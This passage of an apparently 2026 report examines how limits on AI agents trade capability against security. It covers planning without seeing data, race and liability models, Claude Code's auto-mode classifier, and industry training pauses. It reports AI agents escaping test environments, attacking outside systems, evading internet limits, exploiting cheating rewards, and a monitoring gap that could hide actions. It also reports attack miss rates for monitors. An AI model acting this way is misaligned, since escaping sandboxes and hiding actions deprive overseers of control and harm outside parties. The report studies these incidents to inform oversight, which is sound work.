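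The results support the broader claim that better models cope better when they plan without seeing the environment. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about half of the MultiAgentDojo tasks, more than twice as much as GPT-5.5. Flash-Lite lost only 20.6 points, but its original success rate was low, and it kept only about a quarter of it.

On AssetOpsBench, most of the loss comes from planning without seeing the environment, and little comes from the separate channel for data. Success was 21.6 points lower on average when each agent used CaMeL on its own and could still put data into its instructions. Separating the data lowered it by another 3.2 points. On MultiAgentDojo, however, the separation lowered GPT-4.1's score by a further 13 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 15.

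A planner that can't see tool outputs also needs better documentation of its tools. An ordinary agent can call a function and see what it returns, but a CaMeL planner has to write code that handles the result before the result exists. The researchers therefore added a description of the output format to every tool, which they consider a one-time job for each set of tools.

Most of the remaining failures occurred because the data required an action that the plan didn't include. In several maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't find readings for the requested machine or dates and returned readings for similar ones instead. The orchestrator's program then used the wrong data because its planner hadn't included a check for this.

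A task can also count as complete even when the work is poor. In one example, a user asked for feedback on Dora's and Eve's websites. The planner wrote the feedback into its program before any model had read the sites, and it praised Dora's "clean design and user-friendly interface", although her page contained little more than her email address. Peters-Gill and colleagues present this run as a success. The program could have had the reader write the feedback from the page, so the design didn't force the error, but a planner that can't see the page has no reminder to do this.

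### Fixed plans for robots

An agent can have a fixed plan without being blind, if it sees the environment once before it plans. *DynaHarness* (2026) tests this with a simulated robot arm. A small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, chooses from a library of skills, and faster software carries them out and watches for problems. The study compares three ways of using the same library on 800 trials from LIBERO-Pro:

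| When the agent can change its plan | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never, though it can retry a failed step or repeat it from the start | 63.75% |
| After each successful step, using a new observation | 63.88% |
| Also after failures, by replanning, switching skills or adding a recovery step | 74.00% |

Keeping the plan fixed lowered success by 10.25 points. The agent with the fixed plan solved 499 (84%) of the 592 trials that the full version solved. A second run of the full version solved 587 of those 592, so chance explains almost none of the loss.

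The middle row shows that looking at the scene again after each successful step added only one net success in 800 trials. Nearly all of the benefit came from having more ways to respond when something went wrong. This may be why NOVA's fallbacks helped so much on the desktop, since they let a plan written in advance respond to failures.

The 10-point loss is a poor estimate of how much blind planning hurts performance. The fixed planner saw the starting scene, and the simulator supplied the positions of objects as the robot worked, so this agent had more information than a CaMeL planner. But its plan had no branches, which made it more rigid than a NOVA plan.

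The full version had other advantages too. It used 30% more simulation steps, partly because in 201 trials it kept trying until its budget ran out, compared with 17 trials for the fixed plan. The researchers had also developed the skills and control rules on the same 800 starting positions, with the full version in mind. The loss ranged from 1 point on short tasks with moved objects to 18.5 points on longer tasks with changed instructions.

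In *AEROS*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap on three tasks with another simulated robot arm. Their system, which can replan and recover from failures, succeeded in every trial, while a simple pipeline succeeded in 67% to 73% of trials. Since AEROS also has its own memory, model of the world and safety layer, the comparison can't show how much replanning contributed.

Two intermediate systems, modelled on published methods, scored 92% to 93%. One uses behaviour trees, which let robot designers specify retries and fallbacks in advance. Its score suggests that prepared responses can provide most of the benefit on simple tasks, but tasks on which a system scores 100% are unlikely to show the limits of any method.

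### Tasks whose next step is in the data

A single-shot plan can handle an unknown value much more easily than an unknown list of steps. In the booking request, the unknown value is the time of Anna's meeting, and the planner can write "book the time in the email" without it. If the user instead says "do whatever Anna asks in her email", the planner can't list the steps, because Anna might be asking for a room to be booked, a file to be sent or a trip to be cancelled.

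Foerster and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent and consider them a fundamental limit of the design. The planner could write a loop that gets each action from the reader and carries it out. This would complete the task but also let the email's text determine the actions, which the design is meant to prevent.

A planner can reduce the problem by listing the likely requests in advance. Its program could have separate branches for booking, moving and cancelling a meeting, and use the reader to determine which of these Anna wants. Her email then only selects among three actions the planner has already written. A stronger model can anticipate more requests, so its program can handle more emails, which fits the smaller losses of the newer models in the multi-agent tests. But if Anna asks for something that isn't on the list, the program has to stop, however capable the planner is.

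It could then show the email to the user, who could approve a new request, and the planner would turn that request into a second plan. This would preserve the protection but interrupt the user.

Foerster and colleagues argue from their OSWorld results that computer tasks depend on data less than they appear to. Their agent solved many tasks that seem to require constant attention to the screen. But OSWorld tasks are mostly short and self-contained, and even on these, the agent's first attempt failed on more than 70% of those that Claude had solved when it could see the screen. Longer tasks, such as the OSWorld 2.0 workflows, probably have more points where the next step depends on the contents of a document or message.

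## Why might competition push developers to drop restrictions?

In tests so far, some restrictions have not lowered an agent's performance, while others have cut its successes by half or more. A developer that accepts such a loss for security may have rivals that don't. Some argue that competition will gradually eliminate any restriction that lowers performance, while others argue that restricted systems can remain competitive. The outcome depends largely on who pays when an agent causes an accident.

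### The argument that freer systems win

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in detail in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that restricted systems will lose. A "tool AI" here is a system that only provides information and leaves a person to act on it, not a function that an agent calls. An "agent AI" acts by itself. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed tool AI in 2011 using the example of Google Maps, which ranks routes but leaves the driving to the user.

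The argument is that customers want results. A traveller wants to arrive, and an investor wants profits more than excellent advice about stocks. A system that acts is therefore worth more to them than one that only advises, unless it performs considerably worse.

The next premise is that a person who approves every action becomes the slowest part of the process. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one step helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose an agent takes 60 seconds to prepare a payment and a person takes another 60 to approve it. Removing the person doubles the speed. If a newer model prepares the payment in 6 seconds, removing the person makes the process 11 times as fast, so the speedup from dropping the check grows as models improve.

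Gwern adds that the person may eventually stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human errors, even misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games, and people's main remaining contribution was preparing the openings.

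The remaining premises are about ability. An agent AI can do whatever a tool AI can, because it can always decline to act. Acting also helps a system learn. Random arm movements may not include a single successful grip, but a robot that tries its best guess and builds on the result can make progress. Choosing its own examples helps a system learn too. In a textbook problem, finding a cut-off point on a line to within one part in a thousand takes on the order of 1,000 examples if they are random, but only about 10 if the learner picks each one.

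The essay concedes that laws and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there." *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It), an online companion to a book on AI risk, similarly argues that today's AI companies build more agentic systems because users want them.

These premises apply unevenly to an agent that can act only through a limited interface. The premise about human delay is a strong argument against approval prompts but a weak one against function lists, because function lists often make an agent faster.

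The claim that an agent can always decline to act repeats the earlier point that extra actions can't hurt an ideal decision maker. Gwern adds the condition that the system must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Current agents don't always meet this condition, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's trouble with long function lists showed.

The learning premise mostly concerns training, and a developer can train a model with a full interface in a sandbox and then sell it with a narrow one. Many of the essay's examples, such as a network that chooses which part of an image to process, need no access to the outside world. The essay makes a sound case that commercial pressure exists, but it doesn't measure how strong that pressure is, and the strength should differ greatly from one restriction to another.

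### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers don't need a general agent to compete. Customers pay for services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every capability. Developers can build many bounded services, some of them agents, and combine them into something as capable as one general system.

In this design, a coordinating service breaks a request into tasks and sends each one to a specialist. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as points in the same mathematical space, so the coordinator can look for the service nearest to the task. If nothing is near enough, another service develops a new specialist. Drexler cites a translation system in which a managing component sent sentence fragments to a few of its thousands of small "expert" networks. The experts specialised in different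 aspects of language during training, although nobody had assigned them roles.

Drexler partly accepts the point about speed. He expects competition to favour direct AI control in missile defence and financial trading, where a slow response loses. But he thinks people can keep control of strategy, because a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. People can choose among these options without slowing the response to events, since they can authorise fast reactions in advance as part of the strategy. For example, a company could let an agent issue refunds below $50 immediately and still decide the refund policy itself.

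The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Drexler mainly argues against a self-improving general agent with open-ended goals. He counts bounded agents as services, so an office agent that books meetings and pays bills would fit his model.

His argument supports restricting components more strongly than restricting whole products. Suppose one service reads mail, another manages the calendar and a third makes payments. Each has a narrow interface, so a fault in the mail reader can't directly move money. But a coordinator that can call all three can do everything they can, so an attacker who misleads it can still cause a payment. If the system can also develop new services, its functions are no longer fixed, and each request can add to them.

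Combining services also has drawbacks. CaMeL's rules lowered success by 7 to 54 points in multi-agent tests. Drexler himself warns that combined services could start to behave like an unplanned agent, and that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He also expects somebody to build a general agent unless others actively prevent it, because many people want to.

### Models of a race

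Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how far rival teams would cut safety in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

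A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The number μ is how much capability counts in deciding the winner. When μ is large, the more capable team usually wins, and a team gains little by taking fewer safety precautions.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that event the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

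s = μ/(en),

or full safety if the result is above 1. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, every team chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The table applies the paper's formulas for all three states of knowledge, with e = 1. Each cell is the chance of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
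| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 8% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In these cases, the risk rises with the number of teams and falls as capability matters more. It also tends to rise as teams know more, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. Halving enmity (e) lowers the 42% risk in the table to 23%.

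Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk when teams know only their own capability, because the weak ones take the greatest risks and are less likely to win a crowded race. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Armstrong and colleagues also find that full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and the weight of capability are low.

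*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models the race over time between two rival states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or in some cases deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster.

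They find that a state lagging behind its rival can be more dangerous than one that is level. A state too far behind gives up, but one that badly wants to avoid losing and has a fair chance of winning with its weaker technology takes more risks. Once it catches up, it becomes more careful because it can get the same performance more safely.

Safety improvements can also backfire. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, they deploy the weaker version instead if they draw level. A safety advance that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% per attempt therefore raises the chance that the race ends in disaster, an effect called risk compensation.

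A company choosing an agent's interface faces some of the same circumstances. It knows roughly how capable its rivals' agents are from public benchmark scores, so its situation is close to the one in the riskiest row of the table. A company with a weaker model might also offer fewer restrictions to win customers, much as the state that is behind gambles to catch up.

Other assumptions in the two models fit AI agents poorly. Both assume that safety always reduces performance, but many restrictions don't reduce an agent's performance at all. They also assume a single winner, but several companies can sell agents year after year, and any of them can restore a restriction after an accident. Most importantly, the main versions of both models assume a disaster that harms every competitor. A misdirected payment harms one customer, so a company's decision to keep a restriction depends on how much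 of that harm it has to pay for.

### A deployer's calculation

A hypothetical company runs an agent for customers and earns $20 for each task the agent completes. A restriction lowers the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points, which costs the company 0.05 × $20 = $1 per task. The restriction also reduces the chance of a $20,000 accident from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 100,000, which cuts the expected accident cost from $2.00 to $0.20 per task and saves $1.80. The company keeps the restriction because it is $0.80 per task better off with it.

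Now suppose that only $5,000 of the harm falls on the company and $15,000 falls on other people. The restriction then saves the company $0.45 per task, less than the $1 it costs, so the company drops it. It gains $0.55 per task, while everyone else loses an expected $1.35. In general, the company keeps the restriction if

(reduction in accident probability) × (harm it pays for) + (saving in running costs) > (loss in success rate) × (value of a task).

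With these figures and no saving in running costs, it has to bear at least $11,111 of the $20,000, or 56%.

Legal liability can close this gap by making the company compensate its victims. But victims have to discover what happened and prove it. If they succeed in only a third of cases, the company bears an average of $10,000 per accident, and the restriction saves it $0.90, which is still not quite enough to make the restriction worthwhile. Liability also fails when the harm exceeds the company's assets. A company with $5 million can't pay for a $20 million accident, so it bears only a quarter of the harm.

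Insurance can make a rare loss visible. At 1,000 tasks a month, the company notices the 50 tasks it loses to the restriction, but without the restriction it still has a 55% chance of going six months with no accident. It could easily conclude that the restriction achieves nothing. An insurer that covers all the harm and sees many such companies could charge $2.00 per task without the restriction and $0.20 with it, plus its own costs. The premium has to depend on the restriction, because insurance that charges everyone the same removes the company's reason to prevent accidents. An insurer can check a list of functions more easily than it can judge how a model will behave.

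A safety advance can also lead a company to drop a restriction, even if the company bears all the harm. If a better filter for malicious instructions halves the accident rate both with and without the restriction, the restriction saves only $0.90 per task, and the company drops it. Accidents then rise from 1 in 100,000 tasks to 1 in 20,000. This is a mild form of the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe. The extra completed tasks are worth more than the extra harm here, but dropping the restriction would be wasteful if the company ignored harm to others.

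### Rules that bind every competitor

Now suppose two such companies compete, each bears the full cost of its accidents, and customers favour the agent with the higher success rate. If only one company drops the restriction, it takes business worth $1.20 per task from the other. The table shows what each company gains or loses per task, compared with a market in which both have dropped the restriction.

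| | B keeps it | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps it | A +$0.80, B +$0.80 | A −$0.40, B +$1.20 |
| A drops it | A +$1.20, B −$0.40 | A $0, B $0 |

Each company earns more by dropping the restriction, whatever its rival does, but both earn more if both keep it than if both drop it. Full liability doesn't solve this problem. Stafford and colleagues find something similar in a version of their model where a disaster mainly harms the state that causes it. States still take excessive risks because losing to a rival also harms them.

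A rule that requires both companies to keep the restriction removes the advantage of dropping it. The rule has to cover every serious rival, including those abroad, and somebody has to check that companies obey it. The rule can also become outdated as models improve.

Rivals may be able to make a deal that both have reason to keep, even where no authority can impose a rule. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the rival that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. When the prize for leading is large, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the rivals. Compliance is easier to check in the agent market, because a company can buy a rival's agent and test some of its limits, but it can't easily inspect agents that the rival uses only internally.

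### When the pressure is weak

Developers may keep a restriction that saves enough money even if no rule requires it. The company that bears only $5,000 of the harm would do so if the restriction also cut running costs by more than $0.55 per task. Some restrictions save money; limiting Codex to a single tool cut its costs on code repair by a fifth. No rule is needed to keep a restriction that raises the success rate, as long as developers measure its effect.

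Customers can supply the missing incentive if they would bear the harm themselves. Suppose the remaining $15,000 of harm falls on the customer. A customer who understands the risk should be willing to pay up to $1.35 more per task for the restricted agent, and the company needs only $0.55 more per task to keep the restriction. A hospital or bank might write this into a contract. The arrangement fails if the customer can't judge the risk, or if the harm falls on someone outside the deal, as when an agent chosen by Anna's colleague leaks Anna's email.

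Competitive pressure to drop restrictions is also weak where a wrong result is worse than no result. For example, a freer agent might complete 80% of tasks and get the other 20% wrong, while a restricted one completes 70%, gets 5% wrong and declines the rest. At $20 per completed task, the freer agent earns $200 more per 100 tasks but makes 15 more errors, so the restricted agent is the better choice once an error costs more than $13.33. An error in a social media post may cost less than that, but one in a tax return will often cost more. A buyer who needs only a few repeated tasks done has even less reason to pay for an agent that can do many kinds.

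The pressure to drop restrictions is strongest where customers can switch easily, accidents are rare and mostly harm outsiders, and the restriction rules out work that customers want. Better models could increase this pressure. In the earlier calculation from MCPWorld, a much stronger model would still lose about 22 points if it had only the function list. At $20 per task, that is $4.40, more than twice what the restriction saves in the invented example. A better model may also cause fewer accidents, which would make the restriction look even less useful. However, stronger models generally lost less from planning without seeing the environment. Developers may therefore face more pressure to drop short function lists than to drop designs that keep untrusted data away from the planner.

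## What have developers and users done with restrictions so far?

Developers have loosened some restrictions and tightened others. Coding agents now ask people for permission less often, largely because users found the requests tiresome. During the same months, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted internet access for models they were still training or testing, after some of those models got into outside computer systems. In a 2025 survey, most firms that built agents for their own work still stopped the agent for human review after a few steps.

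### From manual approval to automatic checks

Developers gave agents powerful tools before giving them much freedom to use them. In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of computer use, which lets its model Claude operate a desktop from screenshots. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, followed in January 2025 and asked users to confirm steps such as placing an order. In July 2025, OpenAI combined a browser and a terminal in ChatGPT agent, which also asked for permission before taking actions with real consequences.

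Claude Code has a shell, so its reach is very wide. Its main limit by default used to be that a person had to approve every shell command and file change. This default, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative", meant that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Users who disliked the prompts could run the agent in a sandbox or switch the prompts off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, and switching the prompts off unsafe in most situations. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode as a third option.

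| Setting | Who checks each action | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user | Constant interruptions |
| Sandbox | Nobody, but the agent works in an isolated area | The user has to configure access for each new capability |
| Bypass | Nobody | Nothing stops a destructive command |
| Auto mode | A classifier, a program that judges each tool call | It can miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one |

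The classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October, it announced that it would extend this default to most other Claude apps.

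This change removes a person from the approval process but leaves the agent's tools unchanged. It loosens the limits for users who used to approve each command and tightens them for those who used to run the agent with no checks. Its overall effect on safety therefore depends on what users were doing before.

### What users did with the prompts

Many users had already weakened the default. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, use of full automatic approval rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with 750 or more. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile for stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the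 median stayed at about 45 seconds.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they step in when something looks unusual.

Anthropic thinks the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests growing trust, but adds that some users may have been adjusting the product to their taste. The rise could also have occurred because heavy users were less cautious from the start, while more cautious people used the product less or gave it up. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged more than four a day. Following the same people over time would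 show whether individuals loosen their limits.

By June 2026, half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic says this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to let the agent run any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

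Users who kept the prompts approved 97% of them. They may still have been reading them, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command was harmless. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Their reasons may have been unrelated to safety, but they were evidently willing to refuse when asked about a whole task rather than a single command.

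### How well people and the classifier caught dangerous commands

Anthropic tested human approval by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The company then gave the same commands to the classifier.

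| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have caught 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The share people caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

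The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code, so the owner of a real project might have caught more. The post also doesn't report the classifier's false alarm rate, which matters because a program that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were correct.

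Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, auto mode's share would look lower if the systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if serious harm was just as common. Users also chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work.

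An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested resistance to prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without any checks, so auto mode's classifier could add almost no protection. In a test by the AI safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 7% of attacks designed to defeat it, down from 12% before Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that a person review actions that make important changes to live systems.

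### Convenience or competition?

User convenience explains the new default well. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the product, according to Anthropic's study of its use, so even a brief prompt becomes a burden when it appears dozens of times a day. The prompts also seem to have prevented few accidents. By the deployer's calculation, a company would drop such a restriction even if it had to pay for all the harm.

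Competition may have contributed, since OpenAI's Codex already had a similar mode, called Auto-review, and Anthropic compares the two products in its announcement. Anthropic also tells business customers that those who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), though the adopters chose the mode themselves and may have been more productive anyway. It also stopped charging subscribers for the extra tokens the classifier uses, which removes one reason to choose a cheaper mode without checks.

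Records of customers who left would help to separate the two explanations. Competition mattered if prompts drove people to rival products, but convenience is enough of an explanation if they stayed and turned the prompts off. The settings data fit the convenience explanation, and Gusto says it adopted auto mode because its engineers were starting to bypass the checks, not because they were switching products. But data on current users don't show how many others had already left.

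Anthropic announced the new default on 7 August, eight days after it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, but that incident doesn't explain the change. Willison (2026) recounts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic's staff said almost everyone at the company uses auto mode too.

Anthropic delayed the change for large business customers to give their administrators time to review it. This fits the argument that customers who would bear the harm have a reason to keep a limit. A better test would be how many of those administrators turn auto mode off once it becomes their default.

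### What firms allowed their own agents to do

Firms that build agents for a particular job have often kept much tighter limits. From April to November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Of the deployed agents in the survey, 68% ran for at most about 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Research prototypes typically ran for much longer.

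A step limit controls how often a person checks the work, not which tools the agent has. The interviews show restrictions on tools as well:

- One agent that investigates faults in live systems can read them but not change them. It writes a report, and an engineer decides what to do.
- The same team gives its agent a simplified set of functions that hides the details of the systems underneath, which limits both what the agent sees and what it can do.
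- Another agent has the same permissions as the employee who is using it.
- Agents that can change code work in a sandbox, and their changes have to pass automatic checks before they take effect.

Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of the main tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each step but can't change the order of the steps. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it confined the agent to a sandbox.

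Pan and colleagues conclude that firms deliberately trade some capability for control. But few can know how much capability they give up, because 15 of the 20 teams had no formal benchmark for their agent.

Developers set these limits mainly because agents were unreliable. When asked about their top priority, 38% of practitioners chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, and 17% chose compliance. Security was often a by-product, since making an agent read-only to prevent mistakes also made it harder to misuse. However, five teams said that fitting the agent into older systems with existing security and compliance requirements had limited its functions or narrowed its use.

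Competition put little pressure on these firms to remove human checks. About two-thirds of the deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewed teams said that such agents were about ten times faster than people doing the same work. As Gwern argued, the person was the slowest part of the process, but the firms were comparing the agent with an employee, not with a faster agent. That may change once all their rivals use agents too.

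These percentages are rough. Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey also ended before the strongest current models came out. Repeating it would help explain why firms set the limits. If they did so because models made mistakes, the number of steps should rise as models improve, but limits that come from regulation should stay much the same.

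Firms may also keep some limits by choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. The February study of Claude Code offers some support, since Anthropic found that users gave its models less freedom than the models could handle.

### Pauses in training and testing

The clearest tightening of restrictions was inside the AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems during tests run by an outside partner. Both companies then paused some of their work, as they describe in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving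 our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Company and time | What stopped | How long | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the environments in which it trains models | About a month | Environments needed new approval before use |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
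| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August | No internet access by default |
| Anthropic, summer | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, longer for some | A classifier that watches for escape attempts |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | No live internet access in training |

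Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI had also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other work case by case.

The September pause followed another accident, on 20 September, when an agent in training got past the limits on its internet access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI first stopped that training run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume only after it had confirmed the fix and tested its defences further. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October.

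*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that models in training at OpenAI still have browser, computer-use and code tools, but that these no longer connect to the live internet. The models use stored and simulated versions of the web instead. This restriction keeps the same tools but limits what the agent can reach, the opposite of giving a coding agent only a shell. It applies to research and not to products. OpenAI stresses in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that these research settings differ from those in which customers use its released models.

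Training offline, only on stored pages, may also leave an agent less prepared for sites that change or that respond to what it submits. To measure this, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on the live web and one on the stored copy, and test both on live sites.

The incidents also suggest that a restriction can encourage an agent to look for a way around it. In OpenAI's September case, the search tool the agent was supposed to use returned irrelevant results. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to confirm that every task is solvable, because an agent that can't complete a task within its limits often looks for other means. It also advises them to tell the agent "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In Anthropic's own incidents, the models were told they had no access when they did, and the company thinks this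 may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real.

### Why the companies tightened their limits

Judging by the timing, accidents were the main cause of the summer and autumn pauses, but not of Anthropic's freeze in April. Anthropic was then producing training environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only once they were fixed. Its earliest security incident also dates from April, but can't have caused the freeze, because nobody noticed it for about three months. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out this delay in a critical letter. A company can evidently tighten its procedures because it has found a problem itself, before any public embarrassment.

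Political pressure is harder to rule out for the later changes. Casar's office pressed Anthropic for answers, and OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Both companies had reason to act before lawmakers or courts did. Internal records of when and why each company made its decisions would help to distinguish concern about accidents from concern about their consequences for the company. It would also help to know whether companies that have had no such incident adopt the same limits. If they do, they are probably responding to the risk itself or to rules they expect.

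The pauses are evidence against a simple version of the argument that competition removes every burdensome limit. OpenAI says its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. OpenAI has an interest in emphasising its sacrifices, and it does not quantify the delays. Still, it accepted them while at least one rival seemed to be speeding up, judging by the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

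The decision was easier because the pauses lasted only weeks. It also helped that Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its own restriction, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. A company loses less by keeping a restriction when a close rival accepts a similar one. It is unknown whether OpenAI would keep its restriction if Anthropic dropped its own.

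OpenAI also presents the restriction as temporary, saying it will keep models in training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Broadening access as safeguards improve resembles the risk compensation in the race models, and whether it makes people worse off depends on how good the safeguards are. In a review of OpenAI's internal systems, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

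### Limited features, promises and rules

OpenAI has also limited a released product, GPT-6 Astra. In August, it concluded that the model might reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. In September, it said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The limit depends on who the customer is and which requests the model accepts, so an ordinary user's agent can have the same shell as a tester's. Ordinary customers have little reason to ask for such a limit, since a cyberattack mostly harms people who never bought the product. OpenAI's framework, fear of liability and fear of regulation are all plausible explanations for it. If OpenAI kept the limit after a rival offered the same capabilities without restriction, that would suggest the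 framework does constrain its decisions.

One developer decision openly took competition into account. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. It dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, safeguards, alignment and public policy, and says it hopes that making its goals public will help its teams coordinate.

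Anthropic may have included the condition about competitors to protect its market position, or because it believes that pausing alone would only let a less careful company take the lead. Its later call for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" is consistent with both motives, since a rule that binds every rival would also protect its position. The two motives would lead to different choices if Anthropic had a chance to join an agreement that slowed it more than its rivals.

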